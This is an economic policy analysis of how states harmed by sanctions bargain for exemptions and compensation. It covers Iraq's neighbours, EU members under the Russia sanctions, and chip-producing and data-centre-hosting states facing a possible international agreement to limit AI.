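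Published figures for Iraq's income from the protocol differ because they measure different things. The $807 million cited in many reports is the value of the oil that Turkey bought between 2000 and 2003. Turkey had paid $767 million of this by March 2003, so the remaining $40 million was probably still owed when the war began. About $230 million of the payments would have been cash.

Both figures leave out the diesel trade of the 1990s. For 1997 to 1999 alone, the White House estimate of $100 million a year would add $300 million, and the Reuters estimate of $400 million a year would add $1.2 billion. Iraq's total income from oil sold to Turkey was therefore almost certainly above $1 billion and could have been twice that.

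### Syria's pipeline

Syria also had reason to feel badly treated. Just before the invasion of Kuwait, it was planning to reopen the pipeline from Iraq and buy 4 million barrels a year at less than half the market price. UN researchers counted the lost discount among Syria's losses from the sanctions. Its claim under Article 50 seems to have brought little aid, though Saudi Arabia had rewarded Syria for joining the coalition. The oil-for-food programme then sent none of Iraq's oil through Syria.

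In May 2000 Syria and Iraq signed a trade protocol that set aside 60 per cent of Syria's payments for Syrian goods, with the rest due in cash. Syria found that repairing the pipeline would be expensive, so Iraq sent a team that did the work in about twenty days. Oil began to flow on 16 November. Between August 2000 and March 2003 Syria paid Iraq $2.8 billion, nearly four times as much as Turkey paid under its protocol. About $1.3 billion of that reached Iraq's central bank in cash, including some $90 million sent to Baghdad in diplomatic bags.

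The United States and Britain, which had kept quiet about Turkey's trade with Iraq, wanted the 661 Committee to ask Syria for an explanation. France and Russia refused to single Syria out and called for a report on every violation. The Russian representative objected that "a question was halfway to an accusation", and later called a letter to Syria alone hypocritical. Whatever their motives, France and Russia had a point, because the American government had spent years excusing two other neighbours for the same offence. Syria's trade was larger and brought Iraq more cash, but the American government had no published rule to explain the different treatment.

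The United States also tried persuasion. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that President Bashar al-Assad had promised three times in one meeting to put the pipeline revenue into a UN account. Syria increased its purchases instead. A year later an American official said that Washington was not willing to let the pipeline damage relations with Syria, according to a Washington Post report that Levin read out at the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Congressional Research Service notes that many experts thought the United States wanted Syria's help against terrorism. The Syrian trade therefore continued, much like the trade that Washington tolerated.

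In 2002 Syria's representative told the committee that no oil was flowing and that his country "had not paid a single cent to Iraq". That October, the United States pointed out that Syria was exporting over 200,000 barrels a day more than its own production could supply. Russia replied that the only reliable information came from Syria.

### Why the 2001 plan failed

On 22 May 2001 Britain submitted a draft resolution detailing "smart sanctions", the American plan to put the neighbours' trade under UN control. Each neighbour could import up to 150,000 barrels of Iraqi oil a day at whatever price it agreed with Iraq. It would pay in goods, or into a national account whose funds Iraq could spend only in that country. UN staff would monitor the border crossings.

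The plan therefore offered compensation through an exemption. Neighbours could legally keep their discounts, and their exporters would have a guaranteed customer. The limit was well above what Turkey and Jordan were importing, but Syria would have had to cut back, since it was soon buying 180,000 barrels a day or more.

But the neighbours could benefit only if Iraq agreed to sell. Iraq stood to lose its cash income, and it threatened to punish anyone who cooperated. Tariq Aziz, its deputy prime minister, warned a senior Turkish diplomat that Turkey would "suffer severe consequences". The main provisions of the British draft offered neither replacement oil nor aid to a neighbour that Iraq cut off. American officials promised to try to address the neighbours' problems, but that did not guarantee oil for their refineries. Insuring the neighbours against a cutoff would have been expensive. At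 2002 prices, just matching the discount that Iraq gave Syria would have cost nearly $800 million a year.

The neighbours also had other objections. Jordan's prime minister told the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, that the plan threatened his country's national security. Assad rejected checkpoints as a violation of Syria's sovereignty and warned that the new sanctions would not be carried out if the Council ignored him. In Turkey, the deputy governor in charge of the Habur border crossing told The Christian Science Monitor, "Of course we want to help our allies, but enough is enough".

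Jordan and Turkey spoke against the plan when the Security Council debated it in late June. Russia, France and China were unwilling to regulate the border trade without the neighbours' support, and Britain withdrew the proposal before a vote. On 3 July the Council renewed the oil-for-food programme without addressing the border trade. Britain had revised its draft in June to exempt the national accounts from UN inspection, which weakened the controls but did not protect anyone from Iraqi retaliation.

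Events that autumn suggested the neighbours were right to worry. Iraq stopped supplying oil to Turkey through the Kurdish region, and the diesel trade at Habur shut down for four months, according to Al Bawaba's *Turkish-Iraqi Habur crossing reopens to diesel transports* (2002). Other press reports blamed the Turkish government, which feared that the income would help Iraq's Kurds set up their own state. When the trade resumed in January 2002, only about 100 trucks a day were due to cross, down from 1,500.

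A hundred trucks could carry fewer than 5,000 barrels a day. The American estimate of 40,000 to 80,000 barrels for March 2002 therefore looks too high, unless traffic recovered within weeks. Inter Press Service reported that shortly before the 2003 war, Turkish guards were letting each returning truck bring in 400 litres of diesel. That was about a twentieth of what the largest containers had held in 1998.

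## Exemptions and guarantees in the European Union's sanctions on Russia

A member of the European Union (EU) can set its terms before a vote on sanctions, because the EU cannot adopt them without its consent. Most of the countries that lost money because of sanctions on Iraq had to ask for help after the Security Council had voted. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Hungary, Slovakia and other EU members have used their veto to win exemptions and promises of help. Belgium, where most of the Russian state money frozen in the EU is held, wanted a guarantee against future losses.

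### What a veto is worth

EU foreign and security policy requires unanimity (Fortune, 2022), so any of the 27 governments can block a new package of sanctions. The governments must also renew the existing economic sanctions every six months. Most energy laws need only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

An EU member can demand far more than its costs because it can stop the other 26 from acting together. A UN claimant without a veto can only threaten to enforce sanctions badly. In a hypothetical case where an EU measure would cost one member €1 billion and be worth €10 billion to the rest, that member could hold out for nearly €10 billion. If the others could get €8 billion of the benefit by acting without it, they would have no reason to pay more than €2 billion. The bargains since 2022 fit this fairly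 well, because holdouts have done best when the others could not act without them.

### The oil embargo of 2022

In early May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a ban on Russian oil. Several central European members depended on the Druzhba pipeline from Russia. Early proposals gave Slovakia until the end of 2024 to comply and Czechia until mid-2024, according to Lee's *Bulgaria Get Exemption until 2024*. Almost a month passed before Hungary lifted its veto, Serbia Energy reported. By then the exemption for pipeline crude had no end date.

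The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022) gave importers until 5 December 2022 to stop buying Russian crude shipped by sea, and until 5 February 2023 to stop buying refined products. Crude that arrives by pipeline stays exempt until the Council, where the member governments vote, decides otherwise. The stated reason is that geography left some members with "no viable alternative supply in the short term". If a landlocked member's pipeline supply is cut off for reasons outside its control, it may import Russian crude by sea until deliveries resume.

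These exemptions came with tighter controls than the 661 Committee placed on Jordan's oil. The exempted members must report their pipeline imports every three months and may not resell the crude. Since February 2023, they have also generally been barred from selling fuel made from it to other countries, so a refinery with cheap Russian crude can't undercut competitors in countries that gave it up. Czechia got ten extra months to buy such fuel from other members, up to its average volume over the previous five years. In December 2022 the EU also allowed Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia to sell diesel made from Russian crude to Ukraine, whose refineries had suffered in the war (SeeNews).

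Bulgaria has a coast, but its prime minister, Kiril Petkov, said that the Lukoil refinery at Burgas needed time to switch from Russian crude and called the exemption "vital for us", according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Petkov*. The regulation let Bulgaria import Russian oil by sea until 31 December 2024 under contracts signed before 4 June 2022. Bulgaria could also lawfully pay more than the EU's price cap, because the cap applied only to Russian oil shipped between countries outside the EU, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU price ceiling on Russian oil does not apply to Bulgaria*.

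### What the pipeline exemption cost the sanctions

Tankers carried two-thirds of the EU's Russian oil before the embargo and the Druzhba pipeline carried the rest, according to Enerdata's *The European Union plans to ban 90% of its Russian oil imports*. Germany and Poland received some of the pipeline oil but announced that they would stop buying it by the end of 2022. EU leaders welcomed this in the minutes of their meeting (European Council, 2022). The two countries' decision left about 10 per cent of the EU's earlier Russian oil imports outside the embargo.

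Druzhba's capacity gives an upper limit for the volume. The pipeline could carry about 1.2 million barrels a day. If it had been full, that third of EU imports would have been 1.2 million barrels, and the exempted 10 per cent would have been about 360,000. At an assumed price of $70 a barrel, Russia would have earned:

360,000 barrels × 365 days × $70 = $9.2 billion a year

The real figure was lower if the pipeline had spare capacity. Russia would not have lost all this revenue without the exemption, because it could have sold some of the oil elsewhere. If it had found buyers for every barrel at a discount of $15, closing the pipeline would have cost it about $2 billion a year. As with Jordan's oil, the compensation helped to finance the target of the sanctions, but Russia could spend the money freely.

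Under the regulation, the exempted members were to find other supplies so that the ban could cover pipeline oil "as soon as possible". But this instruction is in the preamble and has no deadline, yearly target or penalty. A state that benefits from the exemption can also veto a decision to end it.

The exemptions have had uneven results. Bulgaria stopped importing Russian crude in March 2024, ten months before its deadline. Czechia had no deadline but enlarged its connection to a pipeline from Italy and stopped buying Russian crude in 2025. Hungary was still buying it through the Druzhba pipeline in late 2026. Czechia's switch makes the geographical argument for exempting landlocked countries look much weaker than it did in 2022, although a new route costs some of them more than others.

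### Hungary's second exemption

The EU's exemption did not protect Hungary from American sanctions. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Lukoil, one of Russia's largest oil companies. The next month the United States exempted Hungary's purchases of Russian energy, and Hungary agreed to buy American gas. The American exemption ran until 21 November 2026, according to Vesti.az's *США продлили для Венгрии исключения из санкций на российские нефть и газ* (2026).

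The US Treasury extended its guidance on Hungary's Russian oil imports to 19 March 2027, days before it was due to expire, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *U.S. Extends Guidance on Hungary's Russian Oil Imports Until March 2027* (2026). The Hungarian oil company MOL may keep buying crude from Lukoil and its trading arm, Litasco, through the Druzhba pipeline. A related exemption lets the state energy company MVM pay for Russian gas from the TurkStream pipeline. The oil deals must not involve Americans or the US financial system, according to Vesti.az.

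This extension resembles the yearly American waivers for Jordan and Turkey, but its shorter term gives the US more leverage, because Hungary has to ask again after four months instead of a year. The EU, by contrast, gave up most of its leverage in 2022 when it set no end date for its exemption. Hungary's energy minister, István Kapitány, said the extension gave the country time to prepare its supplies for the winter. He planned to discuss oil and gas with the US energy secretary in Warsaw.

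### Slovakia and the eighteenth package

In 2025, Slovakia used its veto over sanctions to seek compensation for a different measure, the Commission's proposed law to end imports of Russian gas by the end of 2027. The law needed only a qualified majority, so Slovakia could not block it alone. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, instead blocked the EU's eighteenth package of sanctions, which targeted Russian banks, energy revenue and the "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade the oil price cap. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions against Russia but fails to pass new package* (2025) reported that EU leaders renewed the existing sanctions at a summit on 26 June but failed to agree on the new package.

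Slovakia's contract with Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, ran until 2034. Fico feared that Gazprom would sue for €16 to €20 billion if Slovakia broke it (Liboreiro, 2025, *Slovakia demands exemption to drop veto on EU Russia sanctions*). He wanted permission to keep buying gas until the contract ended. His foreign minister also asked for €20 billion in support (Babel). The Commission replied that Slovakia would not owe damages, because a legal ban counts as force majeure, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from a contract.

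On 15 July the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sent Fico a three-page letter. According to TASR's *EU Promises Slovakia Support with Phasing Out of Russian Gas*, she promised:

- a task force to help Slovakia find other supplies
- clearer rules for an "emergency brake" that would suspend the gas ban if prices soared
- a way to reduce cross-border transport fees
- faster approval of state aid
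- possible Commission support in arbitration cases over the gas phase-out
- work with Slovakia on using EU funds to help households and industry

Fico said that his coalition partners found the offer insufficient and that some had called it "NOTHING". Two days later he gave way, saying that further blocking would endanger Slovakia's interests. The EU adopted the package on 18 July. bne IntelliNews' *EU approve eighteenth sanctions package after Slovakia drops veto* reports that Slovakia had blocked it six times.

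OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, described the result as a guarantee of compensation if gas prices rose significantly. The letter was weaker, because it offered only to explore the use of EU funds and named no sum. The promise on state aid mainly meant that Slovakia could subsidise its households and firms more quickly with its own money. *Slovakia Lifts Block on Russia Sanctions, Accepts EU Guarantees* (Hornak, 2025) reports that Fico also mentioned "internal guarantees", so Slovakia may have received more than the Commission announced.

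The Commission could not deliver all of these promises alone. By October 2025 the European Parliament wanted to delete the clause allowing the EU to suspend the gas ban, according to a Council of the EU paper (2025). The law the EU adopted in 2026 kept a limited version of the clause. A state that accepts a guarantee from one institution has to consider whether the others will honour it.

Slovakia had a real grievance, since it is landlocked and the gas law would cost it more than it would cost most members. But Russia was already supplying less than half of Slovakia's gas imports by July 2025, and Fico did not object to the sanctions he was blocking. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, complained about governments that add new demands once their concerns have been addressed. According to the gas law's preamble, Gazprom had in the past made gas supplies depend on political concessions,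 so an exemption that left a member dependent on it until 2034 could have weakened the EU in later disputes.

Fico probably got so little because his veto could delay the sanctions package but could not stop the gas law. His partners had more to lose by giving him a permanent exemption from that law than by waiting a few weeks for the package.

### Belgium and the frozen assets

Belgium is a frontline state in finance, though it buys little that only Russia can supply. Euroclear, a Brussels company that keeps securities for banks and governments, holds about €185 billion of the roughly €210 billion in Russian central bank assets that the EU has frozen. The EU could not easily use most of that money without Belgium's cooperation.

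In the autumn of 2025 the Commission wanted to lend Ukraine the cash that had accumulated from Russia's frozen central bank assets. Ukraine would repay this "reparations loan" only if Russia paid compensation for the war. Germany, Poland and most other members liked the plan because it spared their own budgets, at least at first. Belgium feared that Russia would win a legal challenge and that Euroclear, and then the Belgian government, would have to return the money.

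*'Fundamentally wrong': Belgian prime minister doubles down on opposition to reparations loan* (Liboreiro, 2025) reports that Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, set out his conditions in a letter that November. He wanted "legally binding, unconditional, irrevocable, on-demand, joint and several guarantees" from the other members. "Joint and several" means that Belgium could have demanded the full amount from any one of them. He wanted them to cover the €185 billion as well as legal costs, interest, lost investment opportunities and any Russian retaliation against Euroclear's holdings in countries friendly to Russia.

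A guarantee like this compensates a state for a loss it may never suffer. De Wever compared the danger to a plane crash, which is unlikely but disastrous. If the chance of losing the €185 billion were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be €3.7 billion, which the EU could easily afford. But if Belgium had to cover the full loss alone, it would owe nearly a third of its yearly output. Belgium accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the EU's economy, so its share would be about €6.5 billion if all members split the loss in proportion to their economies.

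He wanted guarantees payable on demand because Euroclear could default if the other governments took months to find the money. The donors of 1990 had kept Jordan and the other frontline states waiting, but a late payment would be far more dangerous for a financial company.

Euromaidan Press' *EU approves €90bn joint debt for Ukraine as reparations loan hits wall* reports that the other members refused to give Belgium the unlimited guarantees it wanted. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, later suggested that they had also seen the risks and did not want to share them. His point is fair, because governments that thought a Russian victory in court almost impossible should have considered the guarantee cheap. But a finance minister could reasonably refuse to accept unlimited liability, even for an unlikely loss.

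Critics think Belgium exaggerated the danger. The Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* argues that any legal risk arose in 2022, when Belgium and Euroclear froze the assets, and that Belgium could reduce it by leaving the relevant treaties. Jamison Firestone argues in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* (2026) that some of the cash the sanctions have generated does not belong to Russia, so using it would not be confiscation.

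### What the EU did instead

On 12 December 2025 Russia's central bank sued Euroclear, which alarmed the Belgian government (Daily Sabah, *EU agrees on $106B loan to Ukraine, but Russian assets plan unravels*, 2025). Six days later EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, which was close to what De Wever had proposed. Ukraine must repay the loan only after it receives reparations, and the EU reserved the right to use the frozen assets for repayment, according to the European Council (2025). At 3 per cent interest, the borrowing would cost about €2.7 billion a year.

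The agreement also exempted Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia from backing the loan. They are exempt because the other members used enhanced cooperation, which lets a group of EU members go ahead without the rest. The EU had also just moved the freeze on Russian assets to a new legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires only a qualified majority. One government can therefore no longer release the assets by refusing to renew the sanctions.

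Belgium got its way on the loan, but the underlying risk remains. In Kyiv on 18 August 2026, Prévot said that Belgium had no fundamental objection to using the assets if other countries agreed in advance to share the risk, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Belgium open to using frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine* (2026). He was particularly worried about Belgium's investment treaty with Russia, which forbids expropriation. Two diplomats told the newspaper that EU members were considering ending such treaties together, since 17 members still have one with Russia. The EU's twenty-first package, adopted in July, mentions safeguards for companies sued for following the sanctions, but gives no details.

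Later in August, Poland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the money. Prévot replied on 2 September that Belgium's position had not changed, according to Xinhua's *Belgium rejects renewed push on frozen Russian assets* (2026). Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) raised the possibility of an EU custodian for the assets. A custodian might appeal to Belgium if it moved the legal risk to the EU as a whole.

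More governments now want to avoid paying. In November 2026 the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion for 2027, to cover most of a €70 billion shortfall (CNA, *EU proposes 45-billion-euro Ukraine loan for 2027*, 2026). Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia again planned to stay out, joined this time by Bulgaria, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). A summit on the loan and the next EU budget ended without a deal after 14 hours of talks. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, attributed the deadlock over the loan to vetoes by Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, disputes over who should pay, and Germany's demand that members share the burden. Leaders still hoped to reach an agreement in mid-December.

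## What chip-producing and data-centre-hosting states have lost and could lose

An international agreement to limit AI would cost two groups of states the most. Chip-producing states supply a large share of the design, manufacturing, memory or equipment that advanced AI chips need. Data-centre hosts have, or plan to have, large AI computing facilities on their territory. No such agreement exists, so its cost has to be estimated, but US export controls are a partial precedent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it has pressed its allies to do the same. The allies have lost some sales as a result, and in return they have mostly received permission to continue other sales.

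### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It is the only company that makes the most advanced type, known as EUV. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 the Dutch government also restricted exports of some of the older DUV machines.

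At first ASML sold more to China. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) puts China's share of the company's revenue at 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 per cent in the third. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy before the rules tightened, and ASML was also working through old orders. China's share was still 36 per cent in 2024. Measuring the Dutch loss against those years would treat a rush of early orders as normal trade.

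ASML's forecast for 2026 implies that its yearly sales in China will be roughly €1.3 billion lower than in 2024, and its sales elsewhere more than €17 billion higher. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that total revenue rose 15 per cent in 2025, to €32.7 billion, which implies about €28.4 billion in 2024. China's 36 per cent share that year was therefore worth about €10.2 billion. For 2026 ASML expects total sales of €44 to €45 billion, with around 20 per cent, or about €8.9 billion, coming from China, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

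Without the controls, Chinese firms would surely have bought more machines, including EUV machines, but ASML could hardly have built them. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reports that demand exceeds supply, and the company's managers expect shortages to last through 2027 and 2028. During the shortages, many of the machines that China can't buy will go to other customers.

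The Dutch government is more worried about the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). That would put about €9 billion of yearly sales at risk. Members of Congress want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill in December.

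The bill is an unusual threat because the Netherlands would lose much of the trade whether or not it complied, so it would gain very little by refusing. The penalty is also more credible than most because the bill requires the Commerce Department to impose it.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools sooner. He has an interest in saying so, but investors seem to take the possibility seriously. Rumours of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV machines sent equipment makers' shares down sharply in July, according to 虎嗅网. If Dassen is right, the largest loss will come years after the restriction begins and continue after it ends, so an estimate based on one year's lost sales will not include it.

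The Netherlands has asked mainly for the right to set its own export rules. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, while Sjoerdsma was in Washington lobbying against the bill. The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough, Gore-Langton reports, but the bill was still pending five months later.

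### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, sold more to China for a while, and by the spring of 2024 China accounted for almost half of its revenue. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many foreign-made tools but exempted those from countries with similar rules. This was the one real concession Japan and the Netherlands got. It cost the American government nothing, and the MATCH Act could remove it.

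South Korea's problem was different because its two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had built large factories in China that needed American tools. In October 2022 the United States let them keep importing the tools for a year, and in 2023 it made the permission open-ended. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the permission, and it then issued approvals for 2026 only. These terms let the factories keep running but not expand. Like the yearly waivers for Jordan and Turkey, the approvals give the United States leverage, but they are a poor basis for planning a factory that takes years to pay for itself.

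Samsung also lost a market in December 2024, when the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Any loss is no longer visible in South Korea's total exports to China, which rose 154 per cent in the year to November 2026 and passed $30 billion in a month for the first time, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

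Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors, gave up Huawei as a customer in 2020. In November 2024 the United States told it to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. TSMC also needed US permission for its Nanjing factory, and this changed to yearly approval, as it did for the Korean companies. Like ASML, TSMC had other buyers waiting.

American grants to chipmakers are weak compensation for the governments of Taiwan and South Korea. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion, Samsung about $4.7 billion and SK Hynix up to $458 million, but for building factories on American soil, so much of the resulting employment and tax revenue will be in Arizona, Texas and Indiana.

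These states have promised the United States much larger sums than it has offered them. In return for lower American tariffs, Japan pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States in 2025 and South Korea pledged $350 billion. Taiwan followed in January 2026 with $250 billion from its companies. These deals covered cars and many other goods, so the pledges can't be treated as a cost of cooperating on chips. But they show how much these governments will pay to keep access to the American market, which may be why the United States has needed to offer them so little.

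### What hosts have been offered

States that host data centres have bargained mainly over access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on advanced chip sales to most countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, before companies had to comply.

The UAE shows how such a bargain can work. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Side payments normally cost the donor money, but American companies earned money by selling this reward. The United States can also approve the chips in batches, much as a donor might pay in instalments.

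Malaysia is more like Iraq's neighbours, because smugglers can move chips through it. In July 2025 its government began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Malaysia bears the cost of those checks, and in return American companies can keep sending chips to its data centres.

### How much each state depends on AI chips

This evidence is of little use for estimating the cost of a worldwide agreement, because the controls on China closed one market while demand boomed in the others. A worldwide limit might leave no other buyers.

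In November 2026, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about $108 billion (93 per cent) came from data centres. South Korea exported more than $173 billion of chips between September and November, going by the monthly figures in 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. Some of those chips went into phones and ordinary computers. The two figures also overlap because Nvidia's processors contain Korean memory, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

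#### South Korea

Chips made up 51.8 per cent of South Korea's exports in November 2026. Exports equal about half the economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), so chip exports equalled about a quarter of it. They contribute less than that to national income because the factories import materials and machines.

The South Korean government depends on Samsung and SK Hynix for a growing part of its tax revenue. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026), the government expects the two companies to make a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won (about $470 billion) in 2026. They made 91 trillion won in 2025. If the treasury collects 20 per cent of the 2026 profit after deductions, it will get about 128 trillion won, roughly a fifth of the 600 trillion won in total tax revenue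 that officials hope for in 2027.

South Korea has yet to collect most of this tax revenue. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix earned 245 trillion won in the first half of 2026 (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*), but paid only 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in those six months (The Korea Times, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*), because companies pay much of their tax the year after they earn the profit. The government is already planning to spend the money. *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil* (Jun, 2026) describes a 2027 budget of more than 800 trillion won. If an agreement cut chip sales next year, the largest loss of tax revenue would come a year later, after parliament had committed to the higher spending.

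The boom is also so fast that any agreed sum would quickly go out of date. In April the government expected 415.4 trillion won of tax revenue for 2026. By the end of September it expected 478.6 trillion, about $47 billion more.

#### Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan

Taiwan's statistics office expects the economy to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026, after 8.76 per cent in 2025, according to trend.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026). In August it forecast 11.05 per cent for 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026). The latest forecast would make the economy 23 per cent larger in 2026 than in 2024. If it would have grown by 3 per cent a year without the AI boom, or 6 per cent in total, the boom would account for about 14 per cent of Taiwan's output in 2026. This estimate is crude, since 3 per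 cent is a guess and Taiwan also earns a great deal from assembling servers, but Taiwan clearly depends heavily on the boom.

The Netherlands is much less exposed. ASML's expected sales for 2026 equal nearly 4 per cent of an economy of about €1.2 trillion, and much of that money goes to foreign suppliers. Japan sells machines and materials to the whole chip industry, but its economy is more than three times as large as the Dutch one, so its loss would probably be a smaller share of national income. A few powerful companies with a lot to lose would still lobby both governments.

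#### The hosts

States that host data centres are less exposed than the sums announced for them suggest. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. At an assumed $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $250 billion to build. But most of that would pay for imported chips and equipment, and the money would be saved if the project were cancelled.

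What the host would lose each year is the income from running the site. If the campus ran at full power all year and paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would spend this much on electricity:

5 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = $2.6 billion a year

Humain's plan for 1.9 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2030 would bring in about $1.0 billion on the same assumptions. Land, staff and taxes would add to this, as would profits where the host's own investment funds are partners. Both countries could offset part of any loss by exporting some of the fuel they didn't burn.

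Foreign companies own most of Malaysia's large data-centre projects. By the end of 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had announced almost $17 billion of investment there, some of it spread over more than a decade. If 40 per cent were spent locally over ten years, Malaysia would receive about $0.7 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of its national income. Later projects would raise that figure. If the investment stopped, the state of Johor, which has many of the data centres, would lose a larger share of its income than the country as a whole.

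These governments might not accept such a calculation. The Gulf states see AI as a source of income after oil, and they want computing power at home so that no foreign government can cut it off. A payment equal to lost electricity sales would not replace that income or the domestic computing power.

### How the design changes the loss

An AI agreement could limit chips, training or buildings, and the choice affects who pays. The table compares five designs.

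| Design | Makers of chips and memory | Makers of equipment | Data-centre hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales only to member states | Lose non-members' orders, but can resell in a shortage | Lose non-members' orders and the servicing of machines already there | Members may gain projects from non-members |
| Monitored production | Pay for inspections and risk leaks of trade secrets | Much the same | Little direct loss |
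| Cap on output of AI processors | Sell fewer processors at higher prices; memory makers may lose | Lose most sales that depend on new factories | Compete for fewer chips |
| Ban on large training runs, other use allowed | Lose some orders now and perhaps more later | Growth slows | Training sites lose work; sites serving users keep theirs |
| Halt to new data centres | Lose most AI orders, and other prices fall | Lose most sales that depend on new factories | Planned sites lose everything; existing ones can charge more |

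If producers may sell only to members, their losses depend almost entirely on which states join. If China stays outside, South Korea and the Netherlands lose a major customer. If the United States and China lead the agreement together, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes, the producers keep both markets and lose little.

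A cap on output could make some producers richer. If it reduced the number of AI processors sold by 20 per cent and the price rose by 30 per cent, revenue would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), and the producers would spend less on materials. Customers would then be compensating the producers through higher prices. Memory prices are already rising because of a shortage. The contract price of one common chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박.

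The gain would be uneven, however. TSMC and Nvidia would have to divide the higher price, so Taiwan might get only part of it. South Korea could lose, because its companies would sell less memory if TSMC made fewer processors. Korean companies would benefit in the same way only if the cap also covered memory.

A production cap that cost Taiwan nothing could still be very expensive for the Netherlands, because the Dutch toolmaker ASML depends on its customers' expansion. A chipmaker that holds its output steady needs repairs and spare parts but few new machines. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 per cent. If a cap stopped all expansion, at most the other 72 per cent would be at risk, since chipmakers would still replace worn-out machines and build factories for other kinds of chip.

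The losses from a ban on large training runs are harder to estimate. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several openly available models already exceed, but would let people keep using existing AI. If training takes 30 per cent of new AI chips, and companies serving users bought two-thirds of the chips the ban freed, orders would fall by only 10 per cent. The loss could be much greater over several years, because customers buy more computing power partly to run better models. It could also be smaller if people are still finding new uses for existing models.

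A halt on new data centres would affect host states unequally. Owners of existing sites could raise their prices, since nobody could build competing ones. The UAE would keep whatever part of its campus was finished and lose the rest. The United States already has far more data centres than any other country, so its companies might profit from a halt that latecomers would see as unfair.

### South Korea under two designs

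South Korea has the most at stake for which good monthly figures exist. The first design lets it sell AI chips only to members, with China outside. The second halts new data centres everywhere. The estimates use four assumptions for both designs:

- Without an agreement, chip exports would stay at the rate of November 2026, which is $63.0 billion a month or $756 billion a year.
- AI data centres buy 60 per cent of these chips by value, or $453 billion.
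- Each dollar of lost exports reduces profits by 80 cents, and the treasury collects 20 per cent of profits.
- A dollar is worth 1,355 won.

The estimate for the members-only design assumes that China buys a quarter of South Korea's chips, the same share it bought of all South Korean exports in November. It also assumes that AI data centres take 60 per cent of China's share, as they do elsewhere. China would then be buying $113 billion of South Korean AI chips a year. If other customers bought 80 per cent of those chips at the same price, South Korea would lose $23 billion a year.

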